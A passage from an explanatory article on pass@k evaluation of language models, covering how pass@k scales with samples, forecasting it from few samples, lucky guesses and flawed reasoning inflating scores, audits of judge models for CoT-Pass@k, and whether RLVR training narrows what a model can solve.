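for large k. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent is α alone, because only α controls the density near zero. The second parameter, β, merely scales the failure rate. Setting both to 1 gives the even spread. Setting both to ½ gives a U-shaped distribution in which many problems are nearly hopeless and as many are nearly certain.

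| Success rates (average 0.5 in every row) | Pass@1 | Pass@9 | Pass@99 | Samples needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.5 | 50% | 99.8% | almost 100% | 7 |
| Even spread (α = β = 1) | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99 |
| U-shaped (α = β = ½) | 50% | 81.5% | 94.3% | about 3,200 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | never |

Bay and Yearick note that halving a failure rate that falls exponentially takes a fixed number of extra samples, while halving one that follows a power law requires multiplying the total number of samples by 2^(1/b). For Pythia on MATH, the *Power (Laws)* paper fits exponents from 0.194 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). Halving the negative logarithm of pass@k would then take about 36 times as many samples for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

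The theorem applies in the limit of large k, where few problems remain unsolved, and some of these models were far from that limit. Pythia-160M still failed on 43% of the problems after 10,000 samples, so its exponent describes the middle of the curve and may not hold at larger k.

A real benchmark also can't follow a power law forever, because it has a finite number of problems and therefore a smallest success rate above zero. Once k is well past 1 divided by that rate, the failure rate falls exponentially towards the share of problems with p = 0, and pass@k levels off at 100% minus that share. This may be why the smaller Llama's curve on MATH steepens near the end.

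It is less clear why success rates cluster near zero in this way. The *Power (Laws)* paper suggests two possible reasons. Benchmark designers may aim for a range of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to write about a curve that happens to be a power law.

### Predicting pass@k beyond the samples drawn

Sampling 10,000 times per problem takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict pass@1,000 from 50 or 100 samples. The unbiased estimator works only up to k = n, and predicting pass@k for larger k requires a model of the success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making this prediction on the samples from Brown and colleagues.

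The most common method estimates pass@k at every k up to n, plots the estimates on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues object that regression assumes independent points, but all of these come from the same counts. For example, if three of ten samples for a problem are correct, that count determines both its estimated pass@1 of 30% and its estimated pass@5 of 91.7%. They add that some points are noisier than others, which an ordinary regression ignores, and that some benchmarks don't follow a power law, while others may follow one only at large k.

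As an invented example of that last problem, suppose the failure rate is 0.95/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A straight line on log-log axes through the failure rates at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts 0.24% at k = 1,000, but the formula gives 2.6%.

In the tests by Kazdan and colleagues, the straight line often predicted pass rates above 100%. The exponential formula that Brown and colleagues used is less crude and can't do that.

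The remedy is to model the counts themselves. Kazdan and colleagues assume that each problem's success rate comes from a beta distribution and that its samples are then independent draws. The probability of seeing c correct samples out of n is

$$\binom{n}{c}\frac{B(\alpha+c,\ \beta+n-c)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

which statisticians call the beta-binomial distribution. They multiply this probability over all problems, find the α and β that make the product largest, and put those values into the formula for pass@k above. An earlier method, from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, had fitted a beta distribution to the ratios c/n after sorting them into bins. It put too many problems near zero and so predicted too low a pass@k. Working with the counts also deals naturally with problems that have no correct samples, since c = 0 is an ordinary outcome.

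Their second change is to give hard problems more samples. The next sample always goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far and, among ties, to the one with the fewest attempts. Whether a problem's success rate is 25% or 75% makes no difference to pass@1,000. If the true rates were known, the best number of samples for each problem would be proportional to

$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)^{2k-1}}$$

This peaks at p = 1/(2k), where the noise in the pass@k estimate is also greatest. For k = 1,000, that is a success rate of 0.05%. The rule only approximates this ideal, but it doesn't require knowing p.

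On the MATH samples, the new method had the lowest error for nearly every k and sampling budget that Kazdan and colleagues tried. The budgets were at most 10,000 samples for the whole benchmark, or under 80 per problem. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. They say they could not easily separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the better fit on real data, so they also ran tests on simulated problems.

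In one simulation, 64 problems had evenly spread success rates and the budget was 256 samples, or four per problem on average. The mean squared error in predicting pass@1,000 was:

| Method | Equal samples per problem | More samples for hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.000017 | 0.000006 |
| Older binned fit | 0.030 | 0.0026 |

In root-mean-square terms, the older method was off by 17 or 5 percentage points and the new one by less than half a point. This test favors the new method because an even spread is a beta distribution, so the model's main assumption was exactly right. The true pass@1,000 is also about 99.9%, so always answering "100%" would give a mean squared error of at most 0.000009, about as good as the new method.

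A harder simulation had 100 problems, half with p = 0.3 and half with p = 0, so pass@k could never exceed 50%. With equal samples for every problem, the method overestimated pass@1,000, because a few failures aren't enough to tell an impossible problem from a hard one. Shifting samples to the unsolved problems quickly brought the prediction down towards the right value. But a beta distribution can't represent a group of problems with p of exactly zero, so its pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version with a separate group of impossible problems.

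#### What the samples can't determine

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that counts of correct answers from n samples per problem do not in general determine pass@k for k above n, even with an unlimited number of problems. If p is a problem's success probability on one sample, the counts determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, but pass@k at larger k also depends on higher powers. The accuracy of a forecast for larger k therefore depends on the assumed distribution of p as well as the data.

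Suppose one benchmark has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another has p = 21.13% for half its problems and p = 78.87% for the rest. With three samples per problem, 0, 1, 2 and 3 correct answers each occur exactly 25% of the time on both benchmarks, so adding more problems would not distinguish them. Yet pass@20 is 95.2% on the first and 99.6% on the second. Singh and Singh build a similar pair for 64 samples, in which one failure rate follows a power law and the other eventually falls exponentially.

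They then used data from Brown and colleagues to calculate how much uncertainty this leaves in the failure rate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the failure rate at k = 1,000 is about 6.7%. Knowing the exact distribution of counts from 16 samples per problem, which is the most that adding problems could reveal, would narrow it only to between 0.09% and 16.8%. With 64 samples per problem, the range is 6.6% to 6.8%.

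Singh and Singh also tested the beta-binomial forecast, fitted to counts from 64 samples on every problem, without the extra samples for hard ones. At k = 1,000, it predicted a failure rate of 8.7% for the smaller Llama on MATH, about a third too high, and 4.3% for the larger one, about 40% too high. For the larger model on GSM8K, it predicted 0.001%, but the real rate is around 0.2%. None of these errors is much more than two percentage points of pass@k, so the forecast is good enough for comparing coverage. On GSM8K, though, it would badly mislead someone who wants to know how many problems will remain unsolved.

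### Reading the far end of a curve

The GSM8K forecast fails because of one problem. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got it right 13 times in 10,000, while its success rate on every other problem in the released data is above 20%. The model's pass@k rises from 99.2% at k = 16 to 99.8% at k = 1,000, and almost all of that rise comes from the growing chance of at least one correct answer to that problem. A smooth distribution fitted to the other 126 problems gives no basis for predicting such an outlier.

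A tiny success rate doesn't always mean a hard problem, either. Brown and colleagues ran CodeContests' own correct Python solutions through the benchmark's tests and found that some failed on 35 of 122 problems, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. On such problems, a model's correct program passes only if it prints the expected output. A cap on answer length can also lower the success rate, and on mathematics problems, lucky guesses can give a model a small success rate on a problem it couldn't otherwise solve.

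Sampling many answers can earn a model credit for matching an error in the answer key. In one GSM8K problem, a man's bets at the races lose him an average of $3.50, but the answer key gives $3. The larger Llama never answered $3 in 10,000 samples, so Brown and colleagues counted the problem as unsolved for that model. The smaller model answered $3 at least three times and got credit for solving it.

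No successes in n samples is weak evidence that p is zero. The largest success rate that still has a 5% chance of producing n failures in a row is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n:

| Samples, all incorrect | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If a model fails a problem in all 100 samples, its estimated pass@100 on that problem is zero, but its true pass@100 would be 95% if its success rate were 3%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct may be unable to solve the two MATH problems it failed in all 10,000 samples, or it may solve them once in 5,000 tries on average and have failed by chance.

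This matters most when someone compares two models by listing the problems that one solved and the other didn't. A problem with a success rate of 1/n has about a 37% chance of going unsolved in n samples. If the same model were run twice with n samples each time, one run would solve the problem and the other wouldn't almost half the time.

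## When a correct final answer is a guess

The verifier on most mathematics benchmarks checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess can count as a solution. This hardly matters at k = 1, but a large k makes at least one lucky guess more likely.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that ignores the question and picks one of these thousand numbers at random is right with probability 0.001, so its pass@1,024 is

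$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%$$

On a contest of thirty problems, this program would solve about 19 at least once. With fewer possible answers, random picks succeed much sooner:

| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 64.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 14.9% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 41.9% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| 21 | 4.8% | 54.2% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

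A real model usually guesses better than this program. Even a flawed solution may get the answer's rough size right or show that the answer is even. The second row applies to a model that has narrowed an AIME answer to 100 candidates. Many benchmark answers are also small numbers, which are easier to guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sorts the 7,500 training problems of MATH by the form of their answers. Small integers are the answers to 24.41% of these problems, and a randomly guessed small integer is right 4.76% of the time, or once in 21.

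The 64% does not estimate how much luck inflates real scores, because most of a model's samples follow some line of reasoning to a particular answer, and the wrong answers often repeat. If only one AIME sample in ten ended in a random pick, those picks would include the correct answer at least once in 1,024 samples for 9.7% of problems. Finding out how often models guess requires examining their samples.

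### A task with thirty possible answers

Dragoi and colleagues chose a task where lucky guesses should be common. It consists of probability questions from OMEGA, a collection of automatically generated mathematics problems, and its test set has only about 30 different answers. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reaches a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 samples. Picking at random among 30 values would reach 98.7% after 128 samples, so the perfect score is almost no evidence of the model's ability.

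Cover@τ, the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ, gives no credit for guessing when τ is above the guessing rate. Random picks among 30 values have a success rate of 3.3% on every problem, so their Cover@τ is 100% up to that threshold and zero beyond it. The base model's Cover@τ also falls quickly and is well below its starting point by τ = 0.2. On a second test set, whose problems differ from the training problems, the base model beats every trained model on pass@k at large k. Its Cover@τ is also high below τ = 0.01, but it drops sharply by τ = 0.025.

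The threshold τ can't separate a lucky guess from a sound argument that the model completes once in fifty tries, because it excludes both. It also has to suit the task, since a τ of 0.2 would not exclude guessing on yes-or-no questions.

Dragoi and colleagues then compared five RLVR methods, all starting from the same base model:

- GRPO, the usual choice, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem.
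- GSPO is a variant that adjusts whole answers instead of single tokens.
- PPO is an older method that uses a second network to predict rewards.
- KL-Cov holds back updates that would make the model's output less varied.
- GRPO-Unlikeliness gives extra reward to correct answers that the model considered improbable.

For five OMEGA tasks, they trained on one set of problems and tested on a less familiar kind. For Reasoning Gym, another source of generated problems, they trained on simple equations and polynomial multiplication and tested on integration. The table gives the results in percent.

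| Method | Integration: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

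On integration, GRPO leads on pass@1 and at τ = 0.2, but at τ = 0.8 it is almost eight points behind KL-Cov and seven behind PPO. On OMEGA, KL-Cov leads on every measure, while GSPO is third on pass@1, fifth at τ = 0.2 and second at τ = 0.8. GRPO, GSPO and PPO are within about half a point of each other on pass@1, so their order on that measure is close to a tie.

The base model's coverage collapses only on OMEGA, falling from 14.9% at τ = 0.2 to 1.1% at τ = 0.8. On integration, it loses about the same share of its coverage as GRPO does. Guessing could explain this difference, since an integral is a formula and hard to guess. A simpler explanation is that the base model is weak on the OMEGA problems, and a weak model has few high success rates whether or not it guesses. Cover@τ uses only final answers, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

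### Reading the reasoning by hand

A person can read a solution to check whether valid reasoning supports its answer. Yue and colleagues did this for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples, because luck matters most there. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. The model trained with RLVR also had 25, and 23 of them had at least one such answer.

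For AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues first removed problems that looked guessable. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Base many times for each answer without any working, and dropped a problem if the model was occasionally right but in fewer than about 5% of attempts. This removed 12 of the 30 problems. The base model solved seven of the remaining 18 in fewer than 5% of samples. Yue and colleagues set one of the seven aside as unclear because the solution skipped steps, and found valid reasoning for five of the other six. The trained model solved six problems in fewer than 5% of samples, and they found valid reasoning for four.

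These checks are good evidence that a base model's rare successes on hard problems are often real solutions. They can't show what pass@k would be if only valid solutions counted, since one valid solution is enough for a problem to pass, even if twenty other correct answers were lucky guesses. The samples are also far too small to compare the two models. Five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to almost 100%, and four out of six with 22% to 96%.

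The result also depends on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues present one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation but writes the sum 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1,924 when it is 2,024. It then writes 437 + 468 as 805 when it is 905. The two errors cancel, so the model reaches the correct answer, 73. A lenient reader would accept this solution because the method is right, but a strict one would reject it.

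In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check solutions by Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models to problems from MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. They defined a false positive as a correct answer with flawed reasoning, such as a misapplied theorem, an unjustified assumption, a calculation error or a missing essential step. They found false positives for every model and dataset, and more on harder problems. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate on AIME than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mainly because it skipped steps and made more logical errors.

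Pass@k dropped the most under human grading. On AIME, Wang and colleagues compared it with best-of-N, in which a scoring model picks one of N samples to submit. Pass@k was far ahead under automatic grading, but the gap was much smaller under human grading, so some of the successes that the scoring model seemed to miss were not real solutions. The models tested predate the long chains of thought of current reasoning models, and a solution that leaves out a step isn't necessarily a guess.

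### CoT-Pass@k: a second model reads the reasoning

People can't read a thousand solutions per problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, gave the job to a language model. Under their measure, CoT-Pass@k, a sample succeeds only if its final answer is correct and a judge model also approves its chain of thought. If d of the n samples for a problem meet both conditions, the estimate is

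$$1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

CoT-Pass@k uses the usual pass@k estimator but replaces c, the number of correct answers, with d, the number of correct answers whose reasoning a judge approves. Suppose three of eight samples have the right answer and the judge approves one of the three. At k = 4, pass@k is 1 − 5/70, or 93%, and CoT-Pass@k is 1 − 35/70, or 50%. CoT-Pass@k is an unbiased estimate of the chance that k samples include at least one correct answer that this judge approves. That equals the chance of getting at least one soundly reasoned correct answer only if the judge is right.

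Their judge is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. The prompt tells it to go through the solution step by step, list calculation, logical and conceptual errors and omissions, and end with yes or no. Since its verdict can change from one reading to the next, it reads each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report the score under three voting rules:

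- **Any-correct:** one approval is enough.
- **Majority-correct:** most verdicts must be approvals.
- **All-correct:** all three verdicts must be approvals.

If the judge wrongly approved flawed solutions 20% of the time, and its errors were independent, a flawed solution would pass all three readings only 0.8% of the time. But a single model tends to miss the same kinds of flaws on every reading, so repeated readings don't remove those errors.

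The examples, all from Qwen2.5-32B, show what the judge is supposed to catch. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The model assumes the rhombus is a square, places the intersection of the diagonals on the curve although the problem puts it at the origin, and gets the correct answer, 480. In another example, the model writes "After calculating the values" and states the right answer without doing the calculation.

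In a third problem, the corners of an octagon are randomly colored red or blue, and the task is to find the probability that the octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The model counts 20 suitable colorings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The true counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer is right. Such an exact match is suspicious. The contest took place before Qwen2.5 came out, so the model may have remembered the answer and adjusted its working to match. Pass@k counts the answer as correct whether the model remembered it or got it by luck.

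Using this measure, Wen and colleagues argued that RLVR improves reasoning even where pass@k shows no gain, a claim that the next section examines. Their argument depends on the judge, but they gave little evidence that it was reliable. They checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand and reported that, in every case, at least one of the three voting rules classified the solution correctly. This is a weak test, because whenever the three verdicts are split, any-correct accepts the solution and all-correct rejects it, so one of them must be right. They listed the judge as a key limitation and called for better judges.

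### An audit of the judge

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judging step by damaging solutions on purpose. They took 720 correctly answered solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models, with 144 from each of five benchmarks: AIME 2026 in English, Portuguese and Turkish, a 2026 Turkish olympiad, and Portuguese school exams. A program then made four altered copies of each:

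- **Numeric error:** it changes one number in the middle of the chain and leaves the final answer correct.
- **Truncation:** it deletes the last quarter of the chain and puts the correct answer back at the end.
- **Final-answer error:** it changes only the final answer.
- **Consistent final-answer error:** it replaces the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere in the solution.

Every wrong number was a near miss, such as the original plus one or with two digits swapped. Three judges read the 3,600 versions three times each, using Wen and colleagues' prompt with a short note about language for the Turkish and Portuguese problems. R1-distill is the original judge, while DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 are larger. These are the shares that each judge accepted by majority vote:

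| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Numeric error | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Truncation | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final-answer error | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Consistent final-answer error | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the chain had no measurable effect on any judge, and deleting a quarter of the chain caused a drop of only 3 to 8 points. The last two kinds of damage make the final answer wrong. In CoT-Pass@k the verifier would remove such solutions before they reached the judge, but they help show what influences its decisions. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 reject most solutions in which only the final answer is wrong. They accept more of them when the wrong number appears throughout, even though the solution then contains more errors. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mostly check whether the chain agrees with the answer.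 R1-distill approves most wrong answers in both cases.

Stricter voting doesn't help. Under the all-correct rule, R1-distill accepted 36% of clean solutions but 67% of truncated ones. The clean score is low partly because 16.5% of the model's readings ended without a verdict, which this rule counts as a rejection. Its verdicts also conflicted on 22% of the clean solutions that received three verdicts.

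Taşaltı and colleagues measured how much the judge changes the score. With Qwen3.6 as the judge and 64 samples per problem, they compared older models (Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters) with newer ones (Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, with at most 9 billion). Averaged over four of the benchmarks, the gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for the older models (95% interval 16.4–23.0) and 4.1 points for the newer ones (2.7–5.5). The gap was exactly zero on all four benchmarks for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the remaining gap comes from judges that run out of tokens before giving a verdict.

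### What a small gap means

Taşaltı and colleagues say that CoT-Pass@k now adds almost nothing to pass@k, which is true of the scores they measured. The small gap between the two scores doesn't show that the judge is at fault, because even a perfect judge would produce one if newer models rarely reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

Part of the change occurs because newer models often have dozens of correct samples per problem, and a problem keeps its credit at k = 64 if the judge approves even one. But the difference remains on problems with only one or two correct samples out of 64, where Qwen3.6 approved 23% of those samples from the older models and 66% from the newer ones. Newer models may reason better, or they may write chains that look more convincing to a judge. Distinguishing these explanations would require readers who can tell which chains are sound.

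The measure still makes a difference for the older models. Qwen3.6, acting as judge, rejected 38% of their correctly answered samples, and three other judges, including R1-distill, found an average gap within two points of Qwen3.6's. The judges may share a bias, so their agreement isn't proof. But they rejected samples most often where a model had few correct ones, which is where lucky guesses should be most common. Wen and colleagues' main comparison involved a Qwen2.5 model, so the audit weakens the support for their result but doesn't overturn it.

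The inserted errors were also mild. Outside the school exams, the median solution ran to between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens, and one altered number in a text that long could pass for a slip. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps used the number. Truncation may also have removed little that mattered, since a long chain may have reached its answer before the last quarter. A judge that misses such damage could still notice a gross error, such as treating a rhombus as a square. The audit shows that these judges' approval doesn't guarantee that the details of a chain are correct, but not how many gross errors they catch. Taşaltı and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a judge should publish its response to inserted errors. Their own test of this used about a sixth as many judging tokens as their main comparison.

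### Stronger judges and other checks

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether stronger models catch more obvious flaws. They started with correct solutions to mathematics problems, mostly from GSM8K and MATH, and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the answer. They deleted a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models graded the results from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

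OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4%. Each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. Their written reasoning shows that they often solved the problem, saw that the answers matched, and accepted the steps without checking them carefully. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and never derived its answer. In open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of a correct final answer with that of a wrong one, and this alone reversed many verdicts.

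Better judges therefore help, but even the best one here passed a sixth of the flawed solutions. People did fairly well on the same kind of task, catching 74.5% of the flaws and solving 80.8% of the problems in a study with 195 participants and GSM8K problems. Missing steps were the hardest flaw for the models to catch, and people did little better than chance on them, so some of the disagreement may be about how much a solution has to spell out. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) found the same weakness in three leading judges, which gave high marks for completeness even to chains with large parts missing.

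Neither training a model specifically to grade reasoning steps nor sorting errors into categories is an easy fix. Sun and colleagues found similar failures in models trained to grade steps. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the errors in GSM8K solutions and counted a problem as passed if at least one correct answer came with an error-free chain of reasoning. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones only 57.8% of the time.

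A different approach is to test whether the chain contributes to the answer at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a chain of L tokens short at every point j and measure the probability q_j that the model then gives to its eventual answer. The causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\text{JS}(q_j,\,q_L)$$

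where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. A second score, sufficiency, asks whether the chain stands on its own. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain, give the rest to another model with and without the question, and check whether it reaches the same answer both times.

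One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. The causal importance of the reasoning chain fell on 19 of them and its sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks with low scores for these measures, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The scores can show that a chain is only decorative, but they don't test whether it is valid, because a model can depend heavily on a wrong chain.

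The surest remedy is to use tasks on which guessing fails. Yue and colleagues treat pass@k on code as a reliable measure of what a model can solve, because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck. Formal mathematics also rules out lucky answers, but Wang and colleagues note that translating ordinary problems into a formal language is still difficult.

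## Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

The best-known use of pass@k on reasoning models is to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RLVR models beat their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but that the base models solve more problems when each gets tens or hundreds of attempts. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ones and loses some of the rarer ones. The 2024 paper DeepSeekMath, which introduced the now-usual RLVR method GRPO, had reported a similar pattern, but only with one model and two benchmarks.

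### Base models against trained models

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions were public models, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only for correct answers. They tested the models on GSM8K, 500 MATH problems, olympiad problems, AIME 2024, the 2023 American Mathematics Competition (AMC), and Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, many of them about physics.

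Yue and colleagues sampled both versions at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME and AMC. They gave both versions the same prompt and left out the worked examples that evaluators often use to show base models the format, because the examples might themselves improve the reasoning.

The curves crossed on all six benchmarks. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two models known for high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started almost 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but still finished behind. The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems with images and on programming problems. The programming result is especially useful because lucky guesses hardly matter there.

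In a histogram of success rates on Minerva problems, Qwen2.5-7B had more problems near 100% after training, fewer near 10% or 20%, and more at exactly zero. Training pushed the rates toward the extremes, which raises the average but lowers pass@k at large k. Zero successes in 128 samples are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, so the model may still be able to solve some of the problems at zero, but less often than before.

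On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it looks, because if two equally good models differed on four problems, one of them would solve all four by chance one time in eight.

#### Coverage during a single training run

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on those problems and 821 others from the same source.

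| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450, while pass@256 fell by two points. The evidence of narrowing is stronger on the held-out problems, where pass@256 fell by 5.2 points in total. Sampling noise could explain a difference of at most about 4.8 points at 95% confidence. The first 150 steps raised held-out pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8, while the next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Stopping at step 150 would have kept most of the pass@1 gain and avoided most of the pass@256 loss.

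#### Looking for the cause

RLVR usually makes a model's answers less varied, which could explain the loss by itself. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Training with 32 samples per problem instead of eight also helped but did not close the gap. Adding a penalty for diverging from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

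Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's solutions were new. They took 16 answers from each version of the model to two AIME problems and used the base model's token probabilities to measure how predictable each answer was. The trained model's answers were among the most predictable, so the base model could easily have written them. This fits their claim that RLVR only reuses existing solutions, but they apply it to every solution, and two problems are too few to support that.

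Distillation, which trains a model on the written answers of a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answers from DeepSeek R1, had a much higher pass@k than the base model at every k. Further training can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve, and pass@k can detect the change.

### How the curves cross

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, the base model has a 5% success rate per attempt on 90 problems and zero on the other ten. Training raises the rate to 70% on 60 of the 90 and lowers it to zero on the other 30. Pass@k is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.95^k) for the base model and 0.6 × (1 − 0.3^k) for the trained model.

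The last column changes one assumption: training leaves the 30 problems with a success rate of 0.5% instead of zero.

| k | Base model | Trained, 30 problems lost | Trained, 30 problems made rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 60.0% | 61.2% |
| 22 | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| 24 | 63.7% | 60.0% | 63.4% |
| 128 | 89.9% | 60.0% | 74.2% |
| 1,024 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 89.8% |

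The trained model is more than nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but its pass@k levels off at 60% after a few samples. The base model's pass@k keeps rising and is higher from k = 22 onward.

In the last column, the curves cross at k = 24 and the base model is almost 16 points ahead at k = 128, although the trained model can still solve all 90 problems. A crossing therefore shows that the trained model has become less likely to solve some problems in a single attempt, but not that it can no longer solve them. Distinguishing these two cases requires a much larger k. Yue and colleagues went up to k = 1,024 on AIME and AMC but stopped at 128 on Minerva, where they report the nine-point gap.

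### How training could lose rare solutions

RLVR learns only from the answers it samples. In GRPO, the model answers each training problem several times, often eight, and a sample's advantage decides how strongly training reinforces it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

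*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026), a workshop paper, bases an explanation on this. When the success rate is p, a group of eight contains no correct answer with probability (1 − p)^8. That is 43% at p = 10%, 66% at 5%, 92% at 1% and 98% at 0.2%. Most groups for a hard problem therefore contain no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same network and makes its output less varied. If this makes a rare correct solution even less likely before a group includes it, training may never recover it.

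Groups in which every answer is wrong give no training signal, but this explains only why hard problems don't improve. The loss of coverage has to come from the drift, which Zhou assumes and does not measure during training. If the explanation is right, coverage should fall mainly on problems that the base model solves rarely but not never.

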